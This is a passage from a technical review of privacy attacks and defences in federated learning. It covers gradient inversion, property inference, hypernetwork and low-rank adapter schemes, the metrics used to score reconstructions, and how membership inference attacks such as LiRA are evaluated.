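| One participant training alone | 93.16% | 81.82% |

The first four rows come from a single training run that updated only the given fraction of parameters at each step. The last row is for a participant with 1% of the data (600 or 1,000 images). When 30 to 150 such participants took turns, accuracy nearly matched that of training on the pooled data. The 0.1% result on SVHN suggests that sharing too little can be worse than not sharing at all.

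Shokri and Shmatikov argued that sharing a small fraction of the parameters could leak only a little information, and only indirectly. Their experiments measured accuracy but did not include an attack.

### A privacy budget for each parameter

The optional noise was meant to provide differential privacy. Shokri and Shmatikov saw that the scheme could leak through both the uploaded values and the choice of which values to upload. They set a privacy budget ε for one pass over the data and divided it by c, the largest number of values a participant may upload in that pass. They used eight ninths of each share for a noisy comparison with the threshold and the rest for noise on the uploaded value.

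They then plotted accuracy against ε/c, the budget per parameter, from 0.001 to 100. These values make the privacy guarantee look much stronger than it is. The convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 parameters, so a participant who shares 10% uploads up to 10,550 values in each pass. At a budget of 0.1 per parameter, ε is 1,055 for a single pass. Reducing ε to 1 would require a per-parameter budget of about 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest value they plotted, and every further pass adds to the total.

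A per-parameter budget limits only what an attacker can learn from one uploaded number. The server sees all of them, and a single training record can influence every one. If each number can multiply the odds that the record was present by up to e^0.1, then 10,550 of them together can multiply those odds by up to e^1,055.

Abadi and colleagues made this objection in 2016, writing that the privacy loss per participant on MNIST exceeded several thousand when counted over the whole model. They also noted that the noise was based on an estimate of how far one record could move the values, although a hard limit was possible. Their own method, DP-SGD, reached 90% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. These ε values cover the whole model and the whole training run, but the training had all the data in one place.

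Shokri and Shmatikov reported that the noisy scheme beat training alone when many participants each shared a large fraction of their gradients. A large fraction also means a large c, and so a large total budget. By 2018 Shmatikov had accepted the criticism, writing with Melis and colleagues that the 2015 approach needs extremely large values of ε to produce an accurate joint model, and so gives little privacy.

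### How a few entries can reveal the whole input

Suppose the input x = (2, −1, 3) from the earlier example enters a fully connected layer with four outputs. Each output's bias gradient is its error signal, and its weight gradients are that signal times x.

| Output | Bias gradient | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8, −4, 12 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 |

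The full gradient has 16 numbers. A participant who shares only the largest quarter by magnitude sends 12, 8, −4 and 4, all from the second output. The attacker divides the three weight gradients by the bias gradient and recovers x exactly. The other 12 numbers would have added no information about x, because every row is the same input multiplied by a different error signal.

The same can happen in realistic networks. The fully connected MNIST network that Shokri and Shmatikov used has 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs in its first layer. The gradient for one output has 1,025 entries, fewer than the 1,401 that make up 1% of the network's parameters. In practice, the largest entries will not all fall in one row, and training on 600 images mixes the inputs together. But because the rows contain overlapping information, an attacker can often combine entries from several of them.

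Phong and colleagues directed their warning about leaking gradients at the 2015 scheme. Melis and colleagues thought the same research group's demonstration was limited because it recovered inputs only partially, assumed a batch of one image, and used only MNIST.

### Why these schemes have no ε

The gradient of a given batch is a fixed list of numbers. Suppose adding one record changes an uploaded value from 0.0312 to 0.0313. An attacker who knows all the other records can compute both values and see which one was uploaded. The value 0.0313 has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, so the release is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, however few entries the participant sends.

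Selective sharing without noise puts no guaranteed limit on what an attacker might do, though a real attacker may not be able to exploit this. Comparing it with DP therefore requires attacking both and measuring the results, which hold only for the attacks tested.

Combining partial sharing with DP-SGD can help. If participants choose which parameters to share without looking at their data, DP-SGD only has to clip and add noise to the shared part. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise has length about 1,000 on a million parameters but about 100 on 10,000, for the same ε. If they instead share the largest gradient entries, the choice depends on the data and uses some of the privacy budget.

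### Early tests of sharing less

Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero before sharing it. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues tested it as a defence against their own attack. Pruning up to 10% of the entries had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the recovered images had obvious flaws, and at higher levels they were unrecognisable. Earlier work on saving bandwidth had compressed gradients more than 300 times without losing accuracy, by correcting for compression errors. Zhu and colleagues concluded that pruning was the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged.

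That conclusion combines a leakage result from one set of experiments with an accuracy result from another. Zhu and colleagues did not report their own classifier's accuracy with pruned gradients. Their attack also tried to match the gradient entries that pruning had set to zero, which an attacker who knows about the pruning can leave out.

They also tried sending each number with fewer bits, and the amount of data sent was a poor predictor of how much leaked. Halving the precision to 16 bits did not stop the attack and left accuracy at 76.1%, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Rounding to 8 bits stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 53.7%.

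Melis and colleagues had tested partial sharing a year earlier against a different attack, property inference, which detects a trait of the training data unrelated to the model's task. Two parties trained a classifier to judge whether student reviews were positive or negative, and one of them tried to learn about the people who wrote the other's reviews. The attacker computed updates for batches with and without a given trait and trained a second classifier to tell them apart. The table gives the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing.

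| Trait the attacker inferred | All updates shared | 50% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author comes from the Antwerp region | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Author's gender | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Whether the review is truthful | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Withholding 90% of the updates barely weakened the attack. Melis and colleagues did not report the review classifier's accuracy at each level of sharing, so the table does not show how much accuracy was lost for the small gain in privacy.

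They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training, expecting the attacker to see gradients for fewer units. But as the share of units switched off rose from 10% to 90%, the attack's AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, while the model's own AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84. They explain that dropout makes each remaining feature more informative and the participants' updates more different from each other.

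Record-level DP does not prevent property inference, because the inferred property belongs to many records. Melis and colleagues tried client-level DP when training a gender classifier on face photographs, but the model did not converge with 30 or fewer participants.

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Pérez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack that needs no individual gradients. A dishonest participant trains a generator, a network that produces images, and uses the joint model to judge them. The generator learns to produce convincing images of a class that the victim holds. The attacker can also influence the joint training so that the victim reveals more detail. Withholding gradient entries does not obviously help, since the attack requires only a joint model that has learned the class well.

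Melis and colleagues replied that these images represent a class, not individual training images. A generated 9 looks like a training image because all 9s look alike. When they trained a generator against their gender classifier, it produced a generic female face that did not reveal which women were in the data. They added that the active version of the attack works only if one participant holds all the examples of a class, and that they knew of no real system where this happens. Their argument implies that, when comparing defences, a lookalike image is weak evidence of leakage unless it is closer to the victim's picture than to other pictures of the same class.

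### Keeping the last layers private

Participants can also keep part of the model private throughout training. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a head, which consists of the last layers and turns those features into class scores. With a private head, each participant trains its own head and shares only the extractor. This can improve accuracy when participants hold different kinds of data, because each head adapts to its owner's mix of classes. Fan and colleagues' own defence, the secret polarization network, also keeps part of the model private.

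Keeping the head private hides the last layer's gradient, whose sign reveals the label, from attackers. It also prevents them from computing the gradient that a candidate image would produce, since that gradient depends on the head.

Keeping the head private does not prevent the division attack, which needs only one layer's gradients. If a network starts with a fully connected layer, the attacker can still recover the input when the gradient comes from a single image. The defence makes more sense for convolutional networks, where the attacker has to search for an image that matches the gradients.

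### Sharing only the network that generates the weights

HyperFL++ withholds more. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each participant has a private head and a private embedding, a list of 128 numbers that the hypernetwork turns into the weights of the participant's feature extractor.

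In each round, the server sends out the averaged hypernetwork. Each participant trains its head for one pass over its data with everything else fixed, then fixes the head and trains the hypernetwork and the embedding for several passes. It uploads only the hypernetwork.

A hypernetwork is normally much larger than the network it generates. Guo and colleagues shrink it by building each row of its weights from two short lists, multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, so two lists of 100 numbers can replace a row of 10,000. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, this cut the upload from 6.9 million numbers in their earlier version, HyperFL, to 70,136, which is fewer than the 115,776 that FedAvg sends.

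The comparison used 20 participants training small convolutional networks for 200 rounds. The attack was the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues, run on 50 images with a batch size of one for 10,000 iterations. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures, in decibels, how close a reconstruction is to the original, so a lower value means better protection. The differential privacy (DP) methods used ε = 4 and added noise before the server saw the updates.

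| Scheme | EMNIST accuracy | EMNIST PSNR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 72.8% | 32.6 | 70.0% | 16.2 |
| pFedHN, hypernetwork on the server | 80.9% | 31.2 | 70.2% | 16.0 |
| DP-FedAvg | 35.1% | 7.7 | 29.1% | 7.9 |
| PPSGD, a more accurate DP method | 71.2% | 9.7 | 52.2% | 9.7 |
| HyperFL++ | 78.2% | 8.9 | 71.8% | 8.3 |

The reconstructions from FedAvg and pFedHN were clearly recognisable, while those from the other three were noise. On these figures, HyperFL++ protects about as well as DP and is more accurate than FedAvg. Guo and colleagues say that it breaks the usual trade-off between privacy and accuracy, but there are reasons to be more cautious.

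HyperFL++'s gain in accuracy over FedAvg probably comes from personalisation. Guo and colleagues credit part of the gain to it. The experiment drew 80% of each participant's data from a few dominant classes, which favours any scheme with a separate model for each participant. pFedHN, which also personalises its models but offers no protection, did better than HyperFL++ on EMNIST. But with 100 participants on CIFAR-10, HyperFL++ reached only 74.8%, compared with 76.2% for FedAvg and 80.1% for pFedHN.

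The comparison with DP is also lopsided, because ε = 4 is far stricter than needed to block this attack. Even the attack by Hayes and colleagues, which assumes a much better-informed attacker, began to work well on CIFAR-10 only at an ε above 1,000. A DP method with much less noise might have blocked the attack tested here with far better accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested only one privacy budget, so their results cannot show which scheme protects better at matched accuracy.

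Guo and colleagues argue that the attack cannot succeed because the server has neither the head nor the embedding, and searching for the image and the extractor's weights together would be too hard. They do not prove this, and the chain rule gives some reason to doubt it. Without compression, the last layer of the hypernetwork computes each extractor weight as a sum of the layer's own weights times a few internal values. The gradient for one row of that layer is therefore the extractor's gradient times one internal value. If the extractor's gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and the internal value is 2, the participant reveals (0.6, −0.2), which has the same direction as the extractor's gradient. Geiping and colleagues' attack uses only the direction.

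Compression and several passes of local training both obscure this signal, and the attacker still lacks the head. Measuring how much each of these contributes would require an attack designed for HyperFL++. Guo and colleagues also did not test membership inference attacks, and because the scheme adds no noise, it has no ε to limit them.

The version for larger models freezes a pretrained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and uses the hypernetwork to generate only small added layers. It reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while FedAvg reached 92.4% when it retrained the whole model and 68.6% when it trained only the added layers. The reconstruction scores cover only the version for small networks.

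### Low-rank adapters

Many federated systems now share only a small number of parameters, simply to save bandwidth. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices whose shared width is the rank. A 384 × 384 matrix has 147,456 weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 12,288, a twelfth as many.

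Sharing only the adapter's gradient makes attacks harder, because more images fit the smaller set of gradient entries equally well. But the adapter still receives the layer's input, so the gradient of its first thin matrix contains mixtures of the inputs, one per unit of rank. In principle, a rank-16 adapter can expose up to 16 different inputs. Consistent with this, DAGER, an attack on language models, works on adapters only if the text has no more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the adapter's rank.

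That limit comes from *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews two earlier attacks on adapters, PEFTLeak and MineGRAD. Both require the server to tamper with the model's weights, which participants might notice. Badiya and colleagues wanted an attack without tampering, so they started from GIAS, an existing attack that searches only among images a generator can produce. Their target was an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer with LoRA adapters.

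Plain GIAS did poorly. It often recovered the right patches in the wrong places because the position parameters were frozen and so had no gradient. Badiya and colleagues therefore had the server specify a model with additional trainable position parameters in every block, which added about 0.016% to the computation. The table shows PSNR for a single image and a single training step.

| Images | GIAS | GIAS with position gradients |
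|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| CelebA faces | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.0 | 20.8 |

Reducing the rank gave little protection. At rank 16, the smallest tested, the position gradients still added 10.7 decibels on CIFAR-10. These gradients come from a very small set of extra parameters, but they helped the attacker more than the adapter's small size hindered it.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and servers normally choose the model. Geiping and colleagues' definition, which does not let the server alter the architecture to suit the attack, would exclude it. Participants might still accept the altered model, since Badiya and colleagues found that the added parameters do not reduce accuracy.

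The attack weakens quickly under more ordinary conditions. At batch sizes of 16 and 32, the position gradients helped much less. When each participant held 16 images and trained for several steps before uploading, PSNR was only about 13 to 14, compared with about 11 for plain GIAS. The generator was also trained on images similar to the victim's, and results were worse when its training images differed more from them.

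Badiya and colleagues also tried standard defences on the adapter gradients and scored the reconstructed images by SSIM (structural similarity), which is 1 for identical images. The reconstructions scored 0.79 without a defence and 0.77 with clipping alone. Gaussian noise reduced the score to 0.31 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and to 0.03 at 0.1. In full training runs, accuracy fell as they increased the noise.

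## How attack success is measured

Badiya and colleagues scored most of their reconstructed images by PSNR but used SSIM when they tested defences, and Melis and colleagues scored property inference by AUC. No formula converts one of these scores into another, and a scheme can look safe by one score and leaky by another.

### Scores for reconstructed images

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the corresponding pixels of two images. Suppose an original image has four pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the attacker recovers (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8). The differences are 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.02, so the MSE is 0.02 / 4 = 0.005.

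PSNR expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixels between 0 and 1, *LightSplit* (2026) gives the formula as PSNR = −10·log₁₀(MSE), which comes to 23 decibels here. Dividing the MSE by ten adds 10 decibels. An exact recovery has an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR, which is why *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) leaves PSNR out of its results.

Relative error is the length of the difference between the two images divided by the length of the original, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖. In the example it is 0.14 / 1.10, or about 0.13.

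SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images within a small sliding window, multiplies the three results at each position, and averages the products over all windows. The score ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained neural network and measures the distance between their features. It depends less than MSE on exact pixel alignment.

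| Score | Value for identical images | Leakage is worse when the score is |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 | Lower |
| Relative error | 0 | Lower |
| PSNR | Infinite | Higher |
| SSIM | 1 | Higher |
| LPIPS | 0 | Lower |

In published tables, the arrow beside a metric can point either way, depending on whether the paper presents an attack or a defence. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attack paper, marks PSNR with an upward arrow because a higher value means a better reconstruction. *LightSplit*, a defence paper, marks it with a downward arrow because a lower value means stronger privacy.

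### How a useless image can score well

An attacker who knows only a photograph's average brightness can submit a uniform grey image. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE is their variance, 0.04, and the PSNR is 14 decibels. Badiya and colleagues' attack scored about the same when participants trained for several steps before uploading. For a foggy scene with a standard deviation of 0.1, a uniform grey image scores 20 decibels.

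Random noise scores about 9 decibels against the first photograph. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, the three protected schemes scored between 7.9 and 9.7 decibels on CIFAR-10, so their ranking is very weak evidence of which one protects best.

SSIM is more reliable in textured areas, where a flat reconstruction has the wrong contrast and scores close to zero. But its formula includes small constants that keep it stable when both windows are nearly flat, so in a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, a flat reconstruction of the right brightness scores about 0.9.

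In real evaluations, SSIM can give similar scores to recognisable and unrecognisable reconstructions. In their ImageNet experiments, Valadi and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.387 for a partly recognisable reconstruction from Swin-T. Reconstructions from two other models scored 0.338 and 0.343, although they showed only traces of overall colour and no visible object. In a separate test on two versions of ResNet-18, reconstructions that kept recognisable content scored 0.054 and empty ones scored 0.041. They therefore looked at the images as well as the scores.

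Pixel scores can also understate how much an attack reveals. If a reconstruction of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is perfect except for a one-pixel shift, every pixel is wrong. The MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 0 decibels, while a grey rectangle scores 6, yet any viewer would recognise the picture in the shifted stripes. The same problem applies to the attack on vision transformers that recovered the right patches in the wrong places.

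Relative error is also misleading for dark images, because it divides by the norm of the original, which is small when most pixels are black. Random noise has a relative error of about 2.6 against a thin handwritten MNIST digit with white strokes on 5% of its pixels, but only 0.65 against a mid-grey photograph, although the attack has failed completely in both cases. If the attacker does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the error can grow without limit. An all-black image always has a relative error of exactly 1, so an attack that scores 2.6 has done worse than one that returns a black image.

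MSE has the opposite weakness on MNIST. An all-black image has an MSE of only 0.05 against the same digit, or a PSNR of 13 decibels, because 95% of the pixels match. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, *LightSplit* also computes its scores on the foreground alone, so that matching black backgrounds cannot hide a failed reconstruction.

### The best image and the average image

If an attack recovers one image out of ten at 30 decibels and the other nine at 10, the average PSNR is 12. That looks like a failed attack, even though one person's photograph has leaked almost perfectly. Averaging the MSE first and then converting to PSNR gives 10.5. The best score, 30, is the one that matters to the exposed person, but it doesn't measure how often the attack works. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient inversion results do vary this much, as with their images of a tench and a black swan.

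A best score also depends on how it was selected. Researchers often run an attack from several random starting points and keep one result. An attacker can keep the run whose gradient most closely matches the observed gradient, but can't pick the run that looks most like the original, because that requires the private data the attack is trying to recover.

In *SoK*, a review of reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to generating surplus images and keeping those closest to the training set. With this method, an attacker could generate every possible combination of pixels and "recover" every training image while learning nothing. They allow selection only if it uses no information about the target data.

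Evaluating a batch also requires matching reconstructions to originals. Wen and colleagues pair each reconstruction with its nearest original and report the average distance. They also report coverage, the share of originals that are nearest to at least one reconstruction, because an attack could otherwise score well by producing the same face repeatedly. For DeepDream, an attack on finished models, they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, and average SSIM rose from 0.08 to 0.35. That increase alone would suggest more leakage, but coverage fell from 100% to 7%. One likely reason for the higher SSIM is that a blurry generic face has a closer match among 20 times as many faces.

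### Whether the scores agree with people

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared the usual scores with human judgement. For each of five image collections, they attacked 14 classification models with Geiping and colleagues' method and showed every reconstruction to five people. For ordinary objects, the annotators picked a class from a list of 20 or called the image incomprehensible. For faces and dog breeds, they judged whether the reconstruction and an original showed the same person or breed. The majority vote decided whether an image counted as recognisable.

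Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 models from most to least leaky, once by the human votes and once by each score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.5 means the two rankings put three quarters of model pairs in the same order. The table omits the minus signs that come from scores where lower means leakier.

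| Score | CIFAR-100 | CelebA faces | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| SSIM | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| LPIPS | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| FID | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| SemSim | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of reconstructions with the set of originals. It was the best of the existing scores on CIFAR-100 but nearly useless on faces. On CIFAR-100, SSIM agreed with people on only about 65% of pairs, so a defence that scores better than another on SSIM has a fair chance of leaking more, as judged by people.

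Sun and colleagues propose SemSim as a replacement. They trained a network on the human votes to place recognisable reconstructions close to their originals and unrecognisable ones far away. The score is the distance between a reconstruction and its original. They tested it only on collections it had not trained on, and it matched human judgements better than any other score in the table. However, it needs human labels, and Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on very different kinds of images. For ordinary objects, "recognisable" also means only that a viewer can name the class, so a generic chair would pass even if the victim's photograph showed a different chair.

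Another option is to automate the recognition. Sun and colleagues tried two ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers. The one with 82% test accuracy reached a τ of 0.70 and the one with 65% reached 0.50, so the result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Wen and colleagues show a worse failure, in which a classifier assigns more than 90% confidence to images that look like random noise. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), which studies networks split between a device and a server, instead uses a vision-language model. The model describes the original and the reconstruction separately, then judges whether the two descriptions identify the same object.

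### Identifying the right image

A stricter test is whether a reconstruction can be matched to one particular training image. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) measures this with image identifiability precision. A pretrained network extracts features from every reconstruction and every candidate image, and a search finds the nearest candidate to each reconstruction. The score is the number of different originals identified correctly, divided by the number of images in the candidate pool, so identifying 64 originals in a pool of 256 gives 25%. A generated image that only resembles the original would usually fail this test. The score depends on the pool, since picking the right image out of 256 is easier than picking it out of every participant's images, the larger pool that the paper uses.

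Balle and colleagues apply the same idea to MSE. They count a reconstruction as successful if its MSE from the target is lower than the average MSE between an image and its nearest neighbour in the data. That average is 0.0232 on MNIST and 0.0291 on CIFAR-10, or PSNRs of 16.3 and 15.4 dB if pixels run from 0 to 1. The undefended CIFAR-10 reconstructions in Guo and colleagues' comparison had an average PSNR of 16.2 dB, which would only just pass.

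Other researchers set a fixed cut-off and report the share of images that pass it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) uses an SSIM above 0.4, chosen by looking at the results, and reports that some good reconstructions fall below it. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021) uses 0.5 as an example cut-off and also counts how often a random image would pass. This count provides a chance level for reconstruction, which most evaluations lack.

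All these scores require the original data, which the attacker does not have. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack that recovers 10% of the records is far less useful if the attacker cannot tell which 10%. A person can often see whether a recovered photograph or sentence makes sense, but in a table of numbers a wrong record looks as plausible as a right one. One earlier attack on tables repeats its search 10 to 30 times and trusts the quarter of the features on which the runs agree best. Diana and colleagues propose an algebraic test that certifies when the attacker has isolated exactly one record, which the attacker can then compute exactly. The natural score is the share of records recovered with a certificate. Their attack requires a server that tampers with the model's parameters, so its success rates do not apply to an honest-but-curious server,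 but any attack could report how often the attacker knows it has worked.

### Scores for text

Diana and colleagues list exact match, token accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE as the usual scores for text. Exact match is the share of texts recovered without error. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that are right, usually compared position by position. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the reconstruction's word sequences, typically one to four words long, also occur in the original. ROUGE, which comes from automatic summarising, measures how much of the original appears in the reconstruction.

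Suppose the original is "the patient has diabetes and takes insulin" and the attacker recovers "the patient takes insulin and has diabetes". The attacker has learned everything that mattered, but exact match is 0 and token accuracy is 3 out of 7, or 43%. ROUGE is 100% if it counts single words and 50% if it counts pairs. Standard BLEU is 0 because the sentences share no three-word sequence. Recovering the original with "asthma" in place of "diabetes" would give a token accuracy of 86%, despite the wrong diagnosis. For records with numbers, the common score is the share of recovered records that match a true record exactly, apart from rounding.

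### Labels and participants

Label recovery and participant tracing have correct answers, so accuracy is the natural score. Accuracy means little without comparing it with random guessing. For label recovery from one example with equally common classes, guessing has an expected accuracy of 1 divided by the number of classes, or 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Batching raises the accuracy an attacker can reach by chance. Suppose a batch holds eight images with eight different labels, and the attacker names eight different classes at random. On average, this gets 8% of the labels right on CIFAR-100 and 80% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. An attack with 85% accuracy is therefore far better than chance on CIFAR-100 but only slightly better on CIFAR-10. Uneven data raises the chance level further, since an attacker who knows that 90% of a participant's images belong to one class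 can always name that class.

Repeated labels also make label recovery harder. *See through Gradients* (2021) extracts the labels of a whole batch from the last layer's gradient before reconstructing the images. Valadi and colleagues describe label recovery as usually straightforward unless a batch has several examples of the same class. Reports of label accuracy should therefore include the number of classes, the batch size and the rule for drawing labels.

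For participant tracing, chance is 1 divided by the number of participants when all hold equal amounts of data. If one hospital holds 60% of the records, an attacker who always names that hospital is right 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues' attack scored 67.1% against a 10% baseline, and the same score would be a much weaker result with two equal participants. One common correction subtracts chance from the score and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, which gives (67.1 − 10) / 90 = 63% for ten participants and (67.1 − 50) / 50 = 34% for two.

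### Membership inference: why accuracy is a poor score

A membership attack scores each record and labels those above a threshold as members. Researchers usually test it on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing has 50% accuracy. In such a test, advantage (TPR minus FPR) equals twice the accuracy minus 1 at the same threshold, so Nasr and colleagues' 79.2% accuracy is an advantage of 0.58. AUC covers all thresholds and is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

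*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average measures such as accuracy don't describe a real threat. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first is a serious privacy breach and the second is useless.

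The same thing happened with a real attack that labels any record with a low loss as training data. On a CIFAR-10 model, the attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident. It was good at identifying images that were not in the training data, because these had unusually high losses.

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring attack success by the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The table shows how four attacks rank on CIFAR-10. The outlier attack makes confident guesses only about the 10% of images least like the others. The difficulty-adjusted attack corrects each image's loss for how hard the image is to classify.

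| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Outlier attack | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Difficulty-adjusted loss | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first three rank in the opposite order by accuracy as they do by TPR. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA's 8.4% TPR means it correctly identifies about 2,100 members and wrongly flags 25 non-members.

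### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, is Carlini and colleagues' own. For a target record and a trained model, the attacker does the following:

1. They draw many random datasets from the same kind of data and train a "shadow" model on each, with the target record in half of them.
2. They ask each shadow model for the probability p that it gives the target's correct class, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values follow roughly a normal distribution, which the raw probabilities do not.
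3. They fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. They ask the real model for its p, convert it in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. They accuse the record if this ratio is above a threshold, which they choose to give the FPR they want.

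Suppose an unusual image has an average value of 6 when it is in the training set and 3 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The real model gives p = 0.995, which converts to 5.3. The ratio is about 11, meaning this result is about 11 times as likely if the image was in the training set as if it was not. For an easy image, the averages might be 5.5 and 5.4, and the same p gives a ratio of almost 1. An attack that uses only the loss would score both images the same, because p is the same for both.

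The same shadow models can be used for every target record, since each leaves out a different half of the data. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them, or 64 for ImageNet. An offline version of the attack needs less compute. It trains shadow models only without the target record, then tests whether the real model is unusually confident on that record compared with them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models.

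LiRA queries only the finished model. In federated learning, it measures what a user of that model could find out, but a curious server also sees each participant's updates in every round. A low LiRA score therefore does not show that a scheme is safe from the server.

### What can shift a LiRA result

The FPR in these tests is the share of non-members wrongly accused, so it does not measure how often an accusation is right. Suppose 1% of a million people are in the training data. With a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker accuses 840 members and 990 non-members, so most accusations are false. If half the people were members, about 99% of accusations would be right with the same TPR and FPR.

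Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured precision using a threshold set from the shadow models. Most tests set the threshold from the real model's scores on its own members and non-members, which an outside attacker could not do. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to avoid overfitting, a threshold intended to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were.

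The training recipe matters even more. The baseline model had 93.6% test accuracy, and LiRA identified 10.3% of its training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied image augmentation and dropout, reduced this to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 94.1%. Starting from a pretrained network reduced it to 0.5%, with 97.0% accuracy. A defence that uses any of these techniques should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same ones.

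Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the list of records LiRA flags at a very low FPR changes a lot from run to run. The underlying ranking is more stable. They cite earlier work on several attacks in which the records flagged in both of two runs usually made up less than 40% of those flagged in either. An attack can score about the same in two runs while flagging different records.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical flaws in these evaluations. One comes from drawing every shadow dataset from the same fixed pool. If each dataset takes half of the pool, the datasets overlap, and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. The measured variance can be as little as half the true variance. Under the normal approximation, AUC depends on the gap between the member and non-member score distributions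 divided by their spread, so with half the variance, a true AUC of 69% would be measured as 76%.

The other flaw arises when researchers pool the scores of all records and apply one threshold. An overall FPR of 0.1% could then mean that ten records out of a thousand have an FPR of 10% while the rest have an FPR of zero. Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can change which defence appears more private, and offer a correction that needs no additional models.

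### What a dataset average hides

TPR at a low FPR is still an average over every record in the data, so it can hide how exposed the most vulnerable one is. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) focuses on that record instead. It illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which only announces whether one particular record is in the training data. That record has no privacy, but over a dataset of 50,000 records, the defence can raise an attack's TPR by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points, above its FPR. The defence therefore passes the standard test, and it looks even safer on a larger dataset.

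Ordinary training has a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and identified 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. They then trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and computed a separate TPR and FPR for every image. An image's FPR is the share of models trained without it for which the attacker would wrongly identify it as a member. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%. The most vulnerable images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as humans labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

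Few researchers can train 20,000 models for each scheme, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are planted records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. They add each of 500 canaries to the training data of a random half of 64 models, and attack only the canaries. This gives 32,000 guesses, of which about 16,000 concern canaries that were left out of training. An FPR of 0.1% then corresponds to 16 false positives, which is enough to measure. A single canary would need thousands of models to give the same precision.

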